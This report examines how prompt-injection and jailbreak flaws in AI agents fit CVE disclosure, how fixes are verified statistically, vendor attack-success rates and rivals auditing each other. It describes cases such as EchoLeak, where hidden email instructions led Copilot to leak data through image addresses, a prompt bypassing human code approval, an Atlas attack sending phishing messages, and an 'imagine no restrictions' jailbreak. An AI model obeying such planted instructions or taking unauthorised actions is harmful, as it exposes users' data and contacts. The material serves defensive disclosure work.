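A flaw can get a CVE number even if it works by misleading the model. CVE records usually refer to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. One type, CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outsiders' text from the developer's instructions. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page gives the example of CVE-2024-3303, which let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a site for hosting code. The record lists the affected versions like any other CVE record. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page includes a more recent case, from August 2026, in a set of Amazon tools for building agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step in which a person approves code before it runs, and users had to upgrade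 to version 0.8.5.

Customers had no new version to install in response to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security made public in June 2025. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a seemingly related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and follow the instructions. It would put the confidential material into an image's address, and the employee's browser would send the material out when it tried to load the image. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

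Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything, but still assigned it a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, and rated it critical. Microsoft had been assigning CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services since 2024. Under OpenAI's policy, the same flaw in a service running only on OpenAI's servers would generally not get a number.

Microsoft's approach seems better for customers, even though a scanning program can't do much with a record like this. A company that used Copilot before the fix may want to check whether any of its data leaked, and it can't unless it knows about the flaw. The CVE number also gives everyone the same name for the attack, which is useful to other vendors whose assistants load images from links.

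### One jailbreak, many models

A jailbreak is harder to fit into the CVE definition of a vulnerability, because it doesn't usually expose anyone else's data. It makes the model break its developer's content rules, but it isn't obvious that these are security rules. The rule about imperfect mitigations is also a reason to refuse a CVE number, because safety training is known to be imperfect.

Assigning CVE numbers would also be a problem. Products with the same flaw should get separate numbers unless they share the faulty code. Competing companies' models don't share the relevant code or training results, so a jailbreak that worked on eight of them would need eight numbers, even if the attacker used the same text each time.

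CERT/CC handled a case of this kind in April 2025. Its note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to "Inception" jailbreak*, describes two jailbreaks that worked on services from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In one, the user asks the model to imagine a scenario in which its usual restrictions don't apply. CERT/CC gave the problem a single number of its own, VU#667211, and collected the vendors' statements in one place. It considered the jailbreaks low in severity by themselves, and reported that several vendors had changed their services.

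The case shows that a coordinator can deal with a shared AI flaw without first settling whether it is a vulnerability. But a note doesn't reach the automatic tools that read CVE records. It also doesn't provide a standard way to compare jailbreaks, which is why Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for a common severity scale. It says such a scale is more necessary because nobody can fully solve jailbreaking, so companies have to decide which cases to deal with first.

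The CVE rules are clearer about shared standards. If there is a safe way to use a standard, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own CVE number. If there is no safe way, one number covers all the products. The products on OX Security's list of MCP flaws mostly have separate numbers, which fits Anthropic's view that developers can use MCP safely. A single number for MCP would have supported OX's view that the standard itself was at fault.

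### Bad tendencies and services that keep changing

Some AI flaws can hurt people badly without anyone exploiting them. Anthropic found that several models began to agree with users who described delusional beliefs, and a model might favour some job applicants because of their names. The CVE Board was already discussing such problems in August 2024. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) ask whether poor output is a vulnerability, and whether it would be one if a company used a medical model for business decisions and got bad advice.

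So far, AI flaws do not seem to fit the CVE system. By October 2025, a working group on AI had drafted guidance for vendors on prompt injection and malicious model files. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models. GovCIO Media's *CISA’s CVE Program and Why it Matters for Zero Trust* reports that the group was exploring how to handle AI flaws unrelated to cybersecurity, and that the program might change its database to keep them separate.

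Vendors draw the boundary in roughly the same place in their own policies. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies. The table shows the share of vendors that accepted each kind of flaw. These shares must come from a smaller group of vendors, since most policies don't mention AI security.

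| Kind of flaw | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Traditional security flaws | 90% |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 90% |
| Inputs altered to make a model misjudge them | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

The Board's 2024 notes also raised the problem of AI services that change daily or more often. The current rules allow a record to use dates instead of version numbers, but someone has to know the dates. Perplexity changed Comet at least twice after Brave's first report, and Brave later found that the attack still partly worked. A record could have used the report date as the start, but would have had no reliable end date. After an incomplete fix, the rules allow an authority to treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability or keep the old number. For Comet, keeping the old number would have been clearer because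 the new attacks exploited the same lack of separation.

### Two proposals for reporting every kind of flaw

Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed a separate system in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). They kept the basic procedure of private report, response and publication, but changed how people decide what counts as a flaw. Developers would publish extended model cards, which describe what a model is for and how it should behave. A reporter could then point to a difference between the card and the model's behaviour, without having to show that anyone could break in.

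This gives developers a reason to promise very little. The proposal therefore lets the scope grow as people discover problems the developer hadn't considered, and it sends disagreements to an independent panel. Automated checks would help confirm the reports, which is important because a claim such as "this model is biased" depends on many answers rather than one.

An exercise at the DEF CON security conference in August 2024 tested a similar approach. *To Err is AI* (2024), by McGregor and colleagues, describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They could win money by showing that the model's documentation needed to change. A panel of the vendor's representatives judged their reports, so the exercise didn't test the independent panel.

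*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and many co-authors, proposes a broader system for reporting AI flaws. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules while testing. AI companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and offer researchers safe harbor. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

### How FLARE-AI works

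FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, is a working form for reporting flaws that puts much of this into practice. Its definition of a flaw is close to part of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. The CVE Program refers to the violation of a security policy, and FLARE-AI adds policies on safety and "other undesirable effects", so people can use the same form to report a biased model or a stolen password.

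The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve sexual abuse material depicting children?

The reporter's answers about harm and bad intentions determine what appears next. For example, questions about attackers appear only if an attacker could plausibly use the flaw. A "yes" to the last question stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.

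The rest of the report identifies the affected product, describes the flaw and the possible harm, and names any policy the flaw may violate. Only six fields are required, but a thorough report can have up to 30. Developers told the researchers that to investigate a problem, they need the model's name and version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through the website, the API or another company's product. Most existing forms don't ask for all of this.

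The reporter can download the report and send it personally, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators. The software suggests recipients based on the products named in the report, then sends the report to the chosen ones by email or directly into their systems. It doesn't keep a copy. The format is machine-readable, so recipients can feed the report into their existing tools, including those built around CVE records.

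The team's comparison of 12 existing systems shows why such a form might help. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The number of required fields ranged from 4 to 20. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms had a question about whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to handle first.

There is much less evidence that FLARE-AI solves these problems. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and asked security researchers to test early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. The testers ran into confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed. The team did not measure whether people report more flaws with the form or whether vendors respond faster, and left that to future work.

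### The case for extending CVE

The best argument for putting more AI flaws into the CVE system is that people already use it. Red Hat, for example, began tracking Anthropic's Hugging Face flaw the day it received a CVE number. A new database would need years to become as widely used. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* adds that without common identifiers, researchers describe the same AI weakness in different ways, which makes it harder to write detection rules and set repair deadlines. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also favours adding standards for AI vulnerabilities to established systems such as CVE. Both companies sell security products, so they benefit when more flaws are catalogued.

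The CVE Program can also overrule a vendor. None of the alternatives has a working equivalent. The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues propose comes closest, but companies would have to agree to accept its decisions.

A practical objection is that the CVE system is already under strain. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers so far that year. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, some participants described ten times as many reports as before, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Most of these reports concerned ordinary software flaws that people had found with AI. If every jailbreak and hallucination also qualified, the people who check reports would have even less time for flaws that users can fix.

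### The case for a separate system

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. It suggests asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model. For most attacks, the answer to both questions is no. Any model that users can query freely is open to jailbreaks and copying, so assigning a CVE to each one would not give users anything they could act on. NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where the database works as intended and the fault lies in the application that passes it an attacker's text.

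NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone has trained on poisoned data so that it misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. The flaw is in a particular file, which users can identify and remove.

NVIDIA develops models, so accepting its argument would mean fewer unwelcome CVE records for the company. But NVIDIA also makes software for running models, and it says flaws in that software should get CVE numbers, so the argument isn't simply self-serving. The argument also supports CVE numbers for most of the flaws that companies have reported in rivals' agents, because an agent is an application. By NVIDIA's reasoning, a browser that lets text on a web page control a user's email account is itself flawed, even if every available model would have followed the instructions in that text.

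The CVE system offers very little for biased and sycophantic models. A separate system can accept statistical evidence and include experts on discrimination or mental health, whom a security team may lack. However, it could become one more form that few people know about. FLARE-AI tries to avoid this by sending reports to existing organisations, but since it keeps no reports, it can't replace a public catalogue.

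I think a flaw should normally get a CVE number if it lets an outsider make the product do something its user didn't authorise. The vendor shouldn't be able to avoid this by blaming the model. Other AI flaws are better suited to a broader reporting system.

### Zenity's Atlas attack in both systems

One example is Zenity's attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser, in which a comment on X led to phishing messages on WhatsApp. Zenity reported the flaw in January 2026 and published it in August, when it was still unpatched.

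Zenity would first have had to ask OpenAI for a CVE number. The exclusion for server-side issues wouldn't have fully applied, because Atlas was a program people installed. OpenAI could still have called the problem a model safety issue, which its policy excludes. In that case, Zenity could have opened a dispute in January, or waited until August and asked for a Root's decision once OpenAI's 72 hours had passed.

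The Root would have had to consider the rule on imperfect mitigations, since the comment got past Atlas's defences against prompt injection. But Atlas's code limited Amazon purchases and had no equivalent limit on messaging a user's whole contact list. That gap is specific and fixable, so a CVE number seems justified. OpenAI's decision to retire the browser wouldn't have ruled one out, because authorities should also number flaws in products that no longer get fixes. The record would have listed Atlas as affected, with no fixed version, and a company whose employees used Atlas could then have found the browser with a routine scan and removed it.

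If Zenity had used FLARE-AI, it would have answered that the flaw hadn't yet caused harm, that an attacker could use it, and that it didn't involve abuse material. It would then have named the Atlas version and described the attack. FLARE-AI would have suggested sending the report to OpenAI, along with coordinators and databases. Zenity could also have added Perplexity, Anthropic and Google, whose agents do similar work in a browser. Those companies could have started checking their own products in January, seven months before the attack became public.

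But no recipient would have been required to decide whether the flaw was real, and companies using Atlas would have learned of it only if one of the databases published the report. Sending a working attack to several competitors also makes a leak more likely. Zenity could have reduced that risk by giving the full attack only to OpenAI and sending the others a description of the missing limit. It could then have requested a CVE number when it published, to warn Atlas's users too.

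## Checking that an AI agent has been fixed

A CVE record usually lists the version that fixed the flaw. Checking the fix takes a minute for the invoicing program but longer for an agent, because the same attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next, an attacker can reword it, and the vendor can change the model without telling anyone. Brave's last retest before publication suggested that Perplexity had fixed Comet, but later testing showed that it hadn't.

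### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose a reporter repeats an attack n times after a fix and it fails every time. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance is 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The reporter can reasonably rule out higher success rates because they would make n failures in a row even less likely.

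| Trials, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

One failed attack is weak evidence that an agent has been fixed. Opera's staff could reproduce Brave's attack on Neon only 10% of the time. At that rate, even with no fix, a single attempt would fail nine times in ten, and 20 attempts would all fail about 12% of the time. It takes 29 failed attempts in a row to rule out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence.

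Even a 1% success rate can be dangerous, because attackers rarely stop at one attempt. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If an attacker posts a hostile comment on a popular page, each visitor who asks an agent to summarize the page triggers another attempt, so there could be 100 attempts in a morning.

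These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to measure their resistance. Strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The 4.7% is probably an average over situations in which the model is easy to fool and others in which it almost never fails. A hundred failed attacks using one test page and one request are therefore evidence about that situation only. A tester should start each trial in a fresh session and vary both the page and what the user asks for.

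### Three kinds of fix

How much a retest can prove depends on what the vendor changed. A fix is easiest to check when it removes an ability or blocks access in ordinary code, as Anthropic did when it stopped Claude Code's Read tool from opening certain system files. Microsoft has developed a broader defence of this kind, FIDES, which controls where information can flow inside an agent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES as deterministic, meaning the same input always gets the same result.

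A tester can check a block enforced in code by sending the forbidden request straight to the tool, without the language model. Code that blocks a request once will block it again under the same conditions, so one trial per route is enough. Finding every route is the hard part. Anthropic had to patch the Claude Code action several times because researchers kept finding new routes.

Filters and user confirmations try to prevent misuse of an ability the agent still has. Google uses both in Gemini, along with a step that removes suspicious web addresses. A filter that scans for hostile instructions is usually a model too, so it can miss an attack on one attempt and catch it on another. Testing it therefore takes many trials. For Claude Opus 4.8 working on code, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attacks succeeded without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 2.09% with them, a reduction of about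 70%.

A tester can check whether a confirmation appears before a risky action, but it matters whether code enforces it or the model decides when to ask. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of this policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. These rates don't show whether a busy user would read the question before clicking "yes".

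When a vendor fixes a flaw by training the model to resist attacks, outsiders have no specific change to inspect. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on realistic examples of hidden instructions to ignore them and follow the user's request. In an email scenario, according to SecurityWeek, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. After this kind of fix, the person who reported the flaw can only estimate how often attacks still succeed, and the estimate covers only the attacks tested.

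Vendors often combine these fixes. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) describes an update that included both a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. If an attack fails when it is retested against such an update, the result doesn't show which part stopped it, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the protection would last after the next model change. OpenAI could find out by switching off one part and testing the other.

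### Attackers who adapt

Repeating one attack hundreds of times gives a good estimate of that attack's success rate, but doesn't show whether the same attack would work in different words. Attackers will rewrite text that stops working. A filter may not recognise the new wording, and the model may obey it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference this makes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, usually after testing with a fixed list of known attacks. The team instead let attackers adapt to each defence, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The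 table gives the results for some of them.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter for hostile text | Above 90% |
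| PIGuard | Filters for hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Attacks from a fixed list had success rates as low as 1% against the two defences at the top of the table and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A vendor that retested a fix with such a list would have concluded that the fix worked. Automated testing isn't always enough either. On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

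These rates show how often a determined attacker can eventually succeed, rather than how often ordinary attacks work. The attackers had ample computing power, and in the automated tests of filters they saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker often wouldn't. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But their main finding agrees with US government tests from around the same period, in which attacks tailored to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, according to the security firm Penligent.

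Some researchers now include adaptive attacks in their own tests. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026) uses a second language model as an attacker that reads each reply and revises its next attempt.

Many failed attempts are weaker evidence that an agent has been fixed than they seem if the attackers weren't very good. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in June in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. If all of them had been independent trials of one attack, the upper limit on its success rate would be 0.05%. Willison thought that vendors' training was making these attacks much harder, but still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

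Testers can reuse attacks that worked on other models instead of inventing every variant themselves. CAISI found that attacks that succeed against more resistant models tend to work on the others too. Gray Swan measured this by re-running 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A retest that includes attacks known to work on the most resistant models is therefore much more demanding than one that only uses reworded versions of the reported attack.

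### The rates vendors publish

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish prompt injection rates for many of their models. The table combines figures from OpenAI's system card with VentureBeat's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
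| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own test, per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own test, per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |

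Both companies' models have become much harder to attack, but Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one product and failed often in another. A vendor therefore can't retest an agent in a coding tool and assume that the result holds for a browser. The newer Opus 4.8 let through 7.03% of single attacks in a coding environment, where Opus 4.6 had let through none. The newer model may have been less resistant or the attacks may have been stronger, and the percentages alone don't show which.

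OpenAI tests Astra with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used to train the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models had already reached top scores on the common tests, so it needed a stronger attacker to find remaining weaknesses. A low rate of successful attacks by GPT-Red shows that the training worked, but attacks from an outside company are better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks. Gray Swan's results for Opus 5 and Astra aren't a reliable ranking, because the models' developers may have used different sets of Gray Swan's attacks.

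Opus 5's zero also needs careful interpretation. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might try, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate would be 2.3%, but attackers don't choose at random, so that limit may not hold in practice. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also cautions that such percentages measure attacks in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in real use.

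None of these figures shows whether a vendor has fixed a particular flaw, because an average over many attacks can improve while the attack in a reporter's proof of concept still works.

### When the model changes

A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can replace the model without changing the product's name or version number. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it published at launch. A reporter who writes only "GPT-5.6 Sol" has therefore not fully identified what they tested.

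An update can improve a model in one way and make it worse in another. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. After a change of model, the vendor has to retest any resistance that comes from training, because it may not carry over. A block in code should keep working as long as nobody changes the code.

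Software developers already check fixes with regression tests, rerunning the test for each old bug before they release a new version. OpenAI does the same with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes going further by running adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

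OpenAI has stopped reporting two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models almost always pass them. This makes sense because a test that every model passes can't measure progress. But old tests are still the easiest way to notice that an old flaw has come back, so vendors should keep running them after they stop publishing the scores.

### What a verification record would contain

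A short public record would let readers judge a claim that an agent has been fixed. The last column of the table below lists what reporters and vendors have published in some cases.

| Item | What to record | Published in the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact version of the product and of the model | Microsoft named the Claude Code release with the fix, but Brave gave no version for Comet |
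| Trials | How many attempts, and how many in fresh sessions | Brave gave no number for Comet |
| Variants | How many rewordings and other routes the tester tried | Brave listed none for Comet, while RyotaK reported several ways around Anthropic's fixes |
| Rate before the fix | Successes out of attempts | Opera gave 10% for Neon |
| Rate after the fix | Successes out of attempts, with the upper limit | Brave gave none for Comet |
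| Date | When the tester ran the trials | Brave and Tenable dated their retests |
| Later retest | The result after a set period or a new model | Brave tested Comet again after publication, and Manifold rechecked Claude Code |

Chaikin and Sahib were unusually open about the dates of their retests and the failure they discovered later. But they didn't report how many trials they ran, so readers can't tell how much weight to put on the words "appears to be patched". NVIDIA had no fix to check because OpenAI decided not to change Codex. Nobody has published success rates for Guan's attack on three coding agents, either before or after the vendors' changes.

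Reporters can easily overlook the attack's success rate before the fix, because they already have a working demonstration. Without that rate, a retest in which every attack fails is hard to interpret. Twenty failures in a row are strong evidence of a change if the attack used to work 90% of the time, but not if it used to work 5% of the time, because an unfixed agent would then produce the same result about 36% of the time.

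The record should also explain how the tester decided that an attack had succeeded. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand and warned that automated graders can be wrong. The record can give the number and general type of variants without printing any of them, so it needn't help attackers.

If the fix is a block in code, the record can simply list the routes, with one trial for each. For a filter or a newly trained model, Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* suggests a sensible standard. Google builds the strongest attacks it can and measures them across many conversations, because weak attacks show little about how vulnerable a system is.

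### Who should test and who should pay

In most of the cases, the reporter did any retesting, apparently without extra pay. That is reasonable when one request is enough to show whether the fix works. But if each attempt on a browser agent takes three minutes, 299 attempts take about 15 hours, and the tester has to start again after every failed fix. A company like Brave can take on that work more easily than an independent researcher can.

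The vendor should pay for most of the work, because it sells the product and decides when to change the model. It can also automate the trials, try each part of a fix separately and add the reported attack to its regression tests. Google already collects new attacks through internal and external programmes and uses them to improve its defences. But a vendor testing its own fix has a reason to stop once the results look good, and may train the model on the same attacks it uses for testing.

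The reporter should get a chance to test the fix before the vendor announces it. A bug bounty could pay a fixed fee for this test, whatever the result, and a further reward for any new way around the fix. Paying only if the fix passed would encourage the reporter to test less thoroughly.

When a vendor has fixed a serious flaw with a filter or by training, an outside evaluator should also repeat the tests at the vendor's expense, using attacks that the vendor hasn't seen. Gray Swan and government institutes such as CAISI already do similar work. The evaluator would need to know when the model changes, and the vendor would have to agree in advance to let the evaluator publish a bad result.

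## What companies gain and lose by auditing rivals

Testing a competitor's agent takes a lot of staff time, and the competitor may not welcome the result. The table compares seven reports by companies with a competing product and reports by security firms without one (the last two rows).

| Report | Relationship to vendor | Channel | Days to first fix | Days to publication | CVE | Reporter's retest |
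|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave on Comet, page text | Competitor | Not stated | 2 | 26 | None recorded | Yes, fix incomplete |
| Brave on Fellou | Competitor | Not stated | No fix recorded | 62 | None recorded | None recorded |
| Brave on Comet, screenshots | Competitor | Not stated | No fix recorded | 20 | None recorded | None recorded |
| Brave on Opera Neon | Competitor | Bugcrowd | 6 | 17 | None recorded | Yes, passed |
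| Brave on Mozilla's Tabstack | Competitor | Not stated | 19 | 19 or more | None recorded | Yes, passed |
| Microsoft on Claude Code | Competitor, investor and supplier | HackerOne | 5 or 6 | 37 | None recorded | None recorded |
| NVIDIA on Codex | Competitor and supplier | Not stated | OpenAI declined to fix it | 293 | None recorded | Nothing to retest |
| Check Point on Claude Code's pre-approved tools | Security firm | Not stated | 19 | 30 for the CVE record, 175 for the full account | Yes | None recorded |
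| Zenity on ChatGPT Atlas | Security firm | Not stated | No fix recorded | Just over 200 | None recorded | Nothing to retest |

Four of the seven reports from rivals led to a fix, each within 19 days, and the other three have no recorded fix. The fastest fix was the one that failed its retest. None of the seven has a recorded CVE number, while Check Point's report got one, but nine reports are too few to show whether the reporter's identity mattered. Five of the seven came from Brave, so the table mostly reflects one company's habits.

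The table includes only published reports. Others may have gone unpublished because the vendor fixed the flaw quietly and the reporter agreed to say nothing, or because the reporter gave up after a rejection. Some audits probably found nothing worth reporting. The table therefore can't show how often rivals test each other's agents or how often vendors respond well.

### Why a company tests, reports and publishes

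A company can learn from a rival's mistakes without telling anyone. In their post on Opera Neon, Chaikin and Sahib wrote that they were working out how to bring agentic browsing safely to Brave's 100 million users. The agent Brave released weeks later included versions of two safeguards they had recommended after the Comet attack. The chance to learn explains why Brave tested its rivals, but not why it reported the flaws, since a report helps the rival improve its product.

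Companies have a better reason to report a rival's flaws when the two share customers. The flaw Microsoft found in Claude Code put some of Microsoft's own GitHub customers at risk. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) describes Google's Project Zero as focusing on flaws that directly or indirectly affect Google's products.

Publishing a report on a rival's flaw brings attention to the company that found it. Chaikin and Sahib's post on Neon describes the attack and then lists Brave's privacy features. It also gives the researchers' names and job titles, which might help Brave recruit engineers, though there is no evidence that it did.

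Auditing a rival's agent mainly takes staff time, which AI has started to reduce. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes how researchers at the security firm Varonis found an undocumented feature of Microsoft's Copilot by repeatedly asking Copilot about its own design. They used the feature in an attack that needed only one click from the user, and Microsoft patched its servers and assigned a CVE number. A rival could question an agent the same way, but its staff would still have to check that the answers were true.

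A company that reports a flaw also risks retaliation. The vendor can close the company's account, look for flaws in its product, or stop cooperating on other business. NVIDIA had more to lose than Brave because OpenAI is one of its customers. None of the published cases includes retaliation for a security report, though a company that feared it might not have reported anything.

The audited vendor gets free expert testing and usually some time to fix the flaw. But it has to investigate on someone else's timetable and may have to explain its defences to a competitor. It also risks bad publicity, even if it refuses to cooperate. NVIDIA published its findings after OpenAI turned down its report. Opera asked for publication to be delayed, and it was.

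### A model of repeated audits

Game theory can help explain why rivals might treat each other fairly. Suppose two companies each find a flaw in the other's agent every year. A company cooperates if it reports the flaw privately and waits for a fix, and defects if it publishes at once to embarrass its rival. The table shows each company's payoff, using made-up numbers.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
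|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting instead of 3. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting instead of 0. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If they play only once, both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

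Repetition can change this. Suppose each company cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let d be the value a company places on next year's payoff relative to this year's, so that d = 0.5 means next year counts half as much. Then:

- Cooperating every year is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + ..., which equals 3/(1 − d).
- Defecting now is worth 5 + d + d² + ..., which equals 5 + d/(1 − d).

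Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5, so cooperation can last.

The 50% threshold depends on the payoffs and on how the companies respond to a defection. If embarrassing a rival were worth 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 75%. With the original payoffs, the threshold would be about 67% if each company copied the other's previous move, because a company could defect, accept one year of punishment and then return to cooperating.

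Cooperation also depends on how likely another round is. A company might value next year at 60% of this year, but if there is a 20% chance that its rival will leave the market first, the effective figure is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, just below the threshold. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI retired Atlas less than ten months after launching it. If both companies know which round will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, which also removes the incentive to cooperate in earlier rounds.

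Audits may also be one-sided. Brave has published several reports on competitors' agents, but there is no public record of Perplexity or Opera reporting a flaw in Brave's. A vendor that can't report flaws in return has to rely on something the model omits, such as the reporter's reputation. For example, Mozilla could see how Brave had treated Opera before dealing with Brave itself.

The model also assumes that each company knows what the other did. Opera appeared to dismiss Brave's report, but its system had rejected the report by mistake. A company that stopped cooperating for good after any apparent defection would have ended the relationship over that mistake.

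If auditing is treated as a game between two companies, users are not players in it. The companies could agree to keep each other's flaws secret forever and never fix them, and both would count this as cooperation. A publication deadline protects users from such an agreement, though it makes the relationship between the companies less comfortable.

### What economists have measured

Economists have studied the related question of whether competition makes vendors fix flaws faster. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, used data on flaws that affected more than one vendor to separate two pressures. One is competition for customers, who can compare how quickly similar products get a fix. The other is the threat of disclosure, because the first vendor to release a patch also reveals the flaw in the other affected vendors'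 products.

Competition brought a patch forward by an estimated 52 days on average, and the threat of disclosure by about 24. Larger vendors also patched faster. A 10% increase in a product's sales was associated with a patch about 2.5 days earlier.

The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), compares flaws shared by different numbers of vendors. It again finds that vendors patch faster when a direct rival has the same flaw, and also when the other affected vendor sells a different kind of product. According to Jo, the data cover 2000 to 2003.

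Jo's own study suggests the opposite. It covers 586 web browser flaws from 2007 to 2016 that three research programmes, including Project Zero, had reported to vendors. It compares how long the flaws took to patch, controlling for factors such as severity, the software's age and the vendor. Patches took 100 days on average, and arrived about five days sooner when the market had one fewer competitor. The effect was smaller when the affected browser dominated the market.

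Jo explains the result with a model in which browsers are free and compete on security. As the number of browsers grows, each company gains fewer users by improving security, so it invests less in it. But 441 of the 586 flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the result may mostly reflect how one company behaved over a decade.

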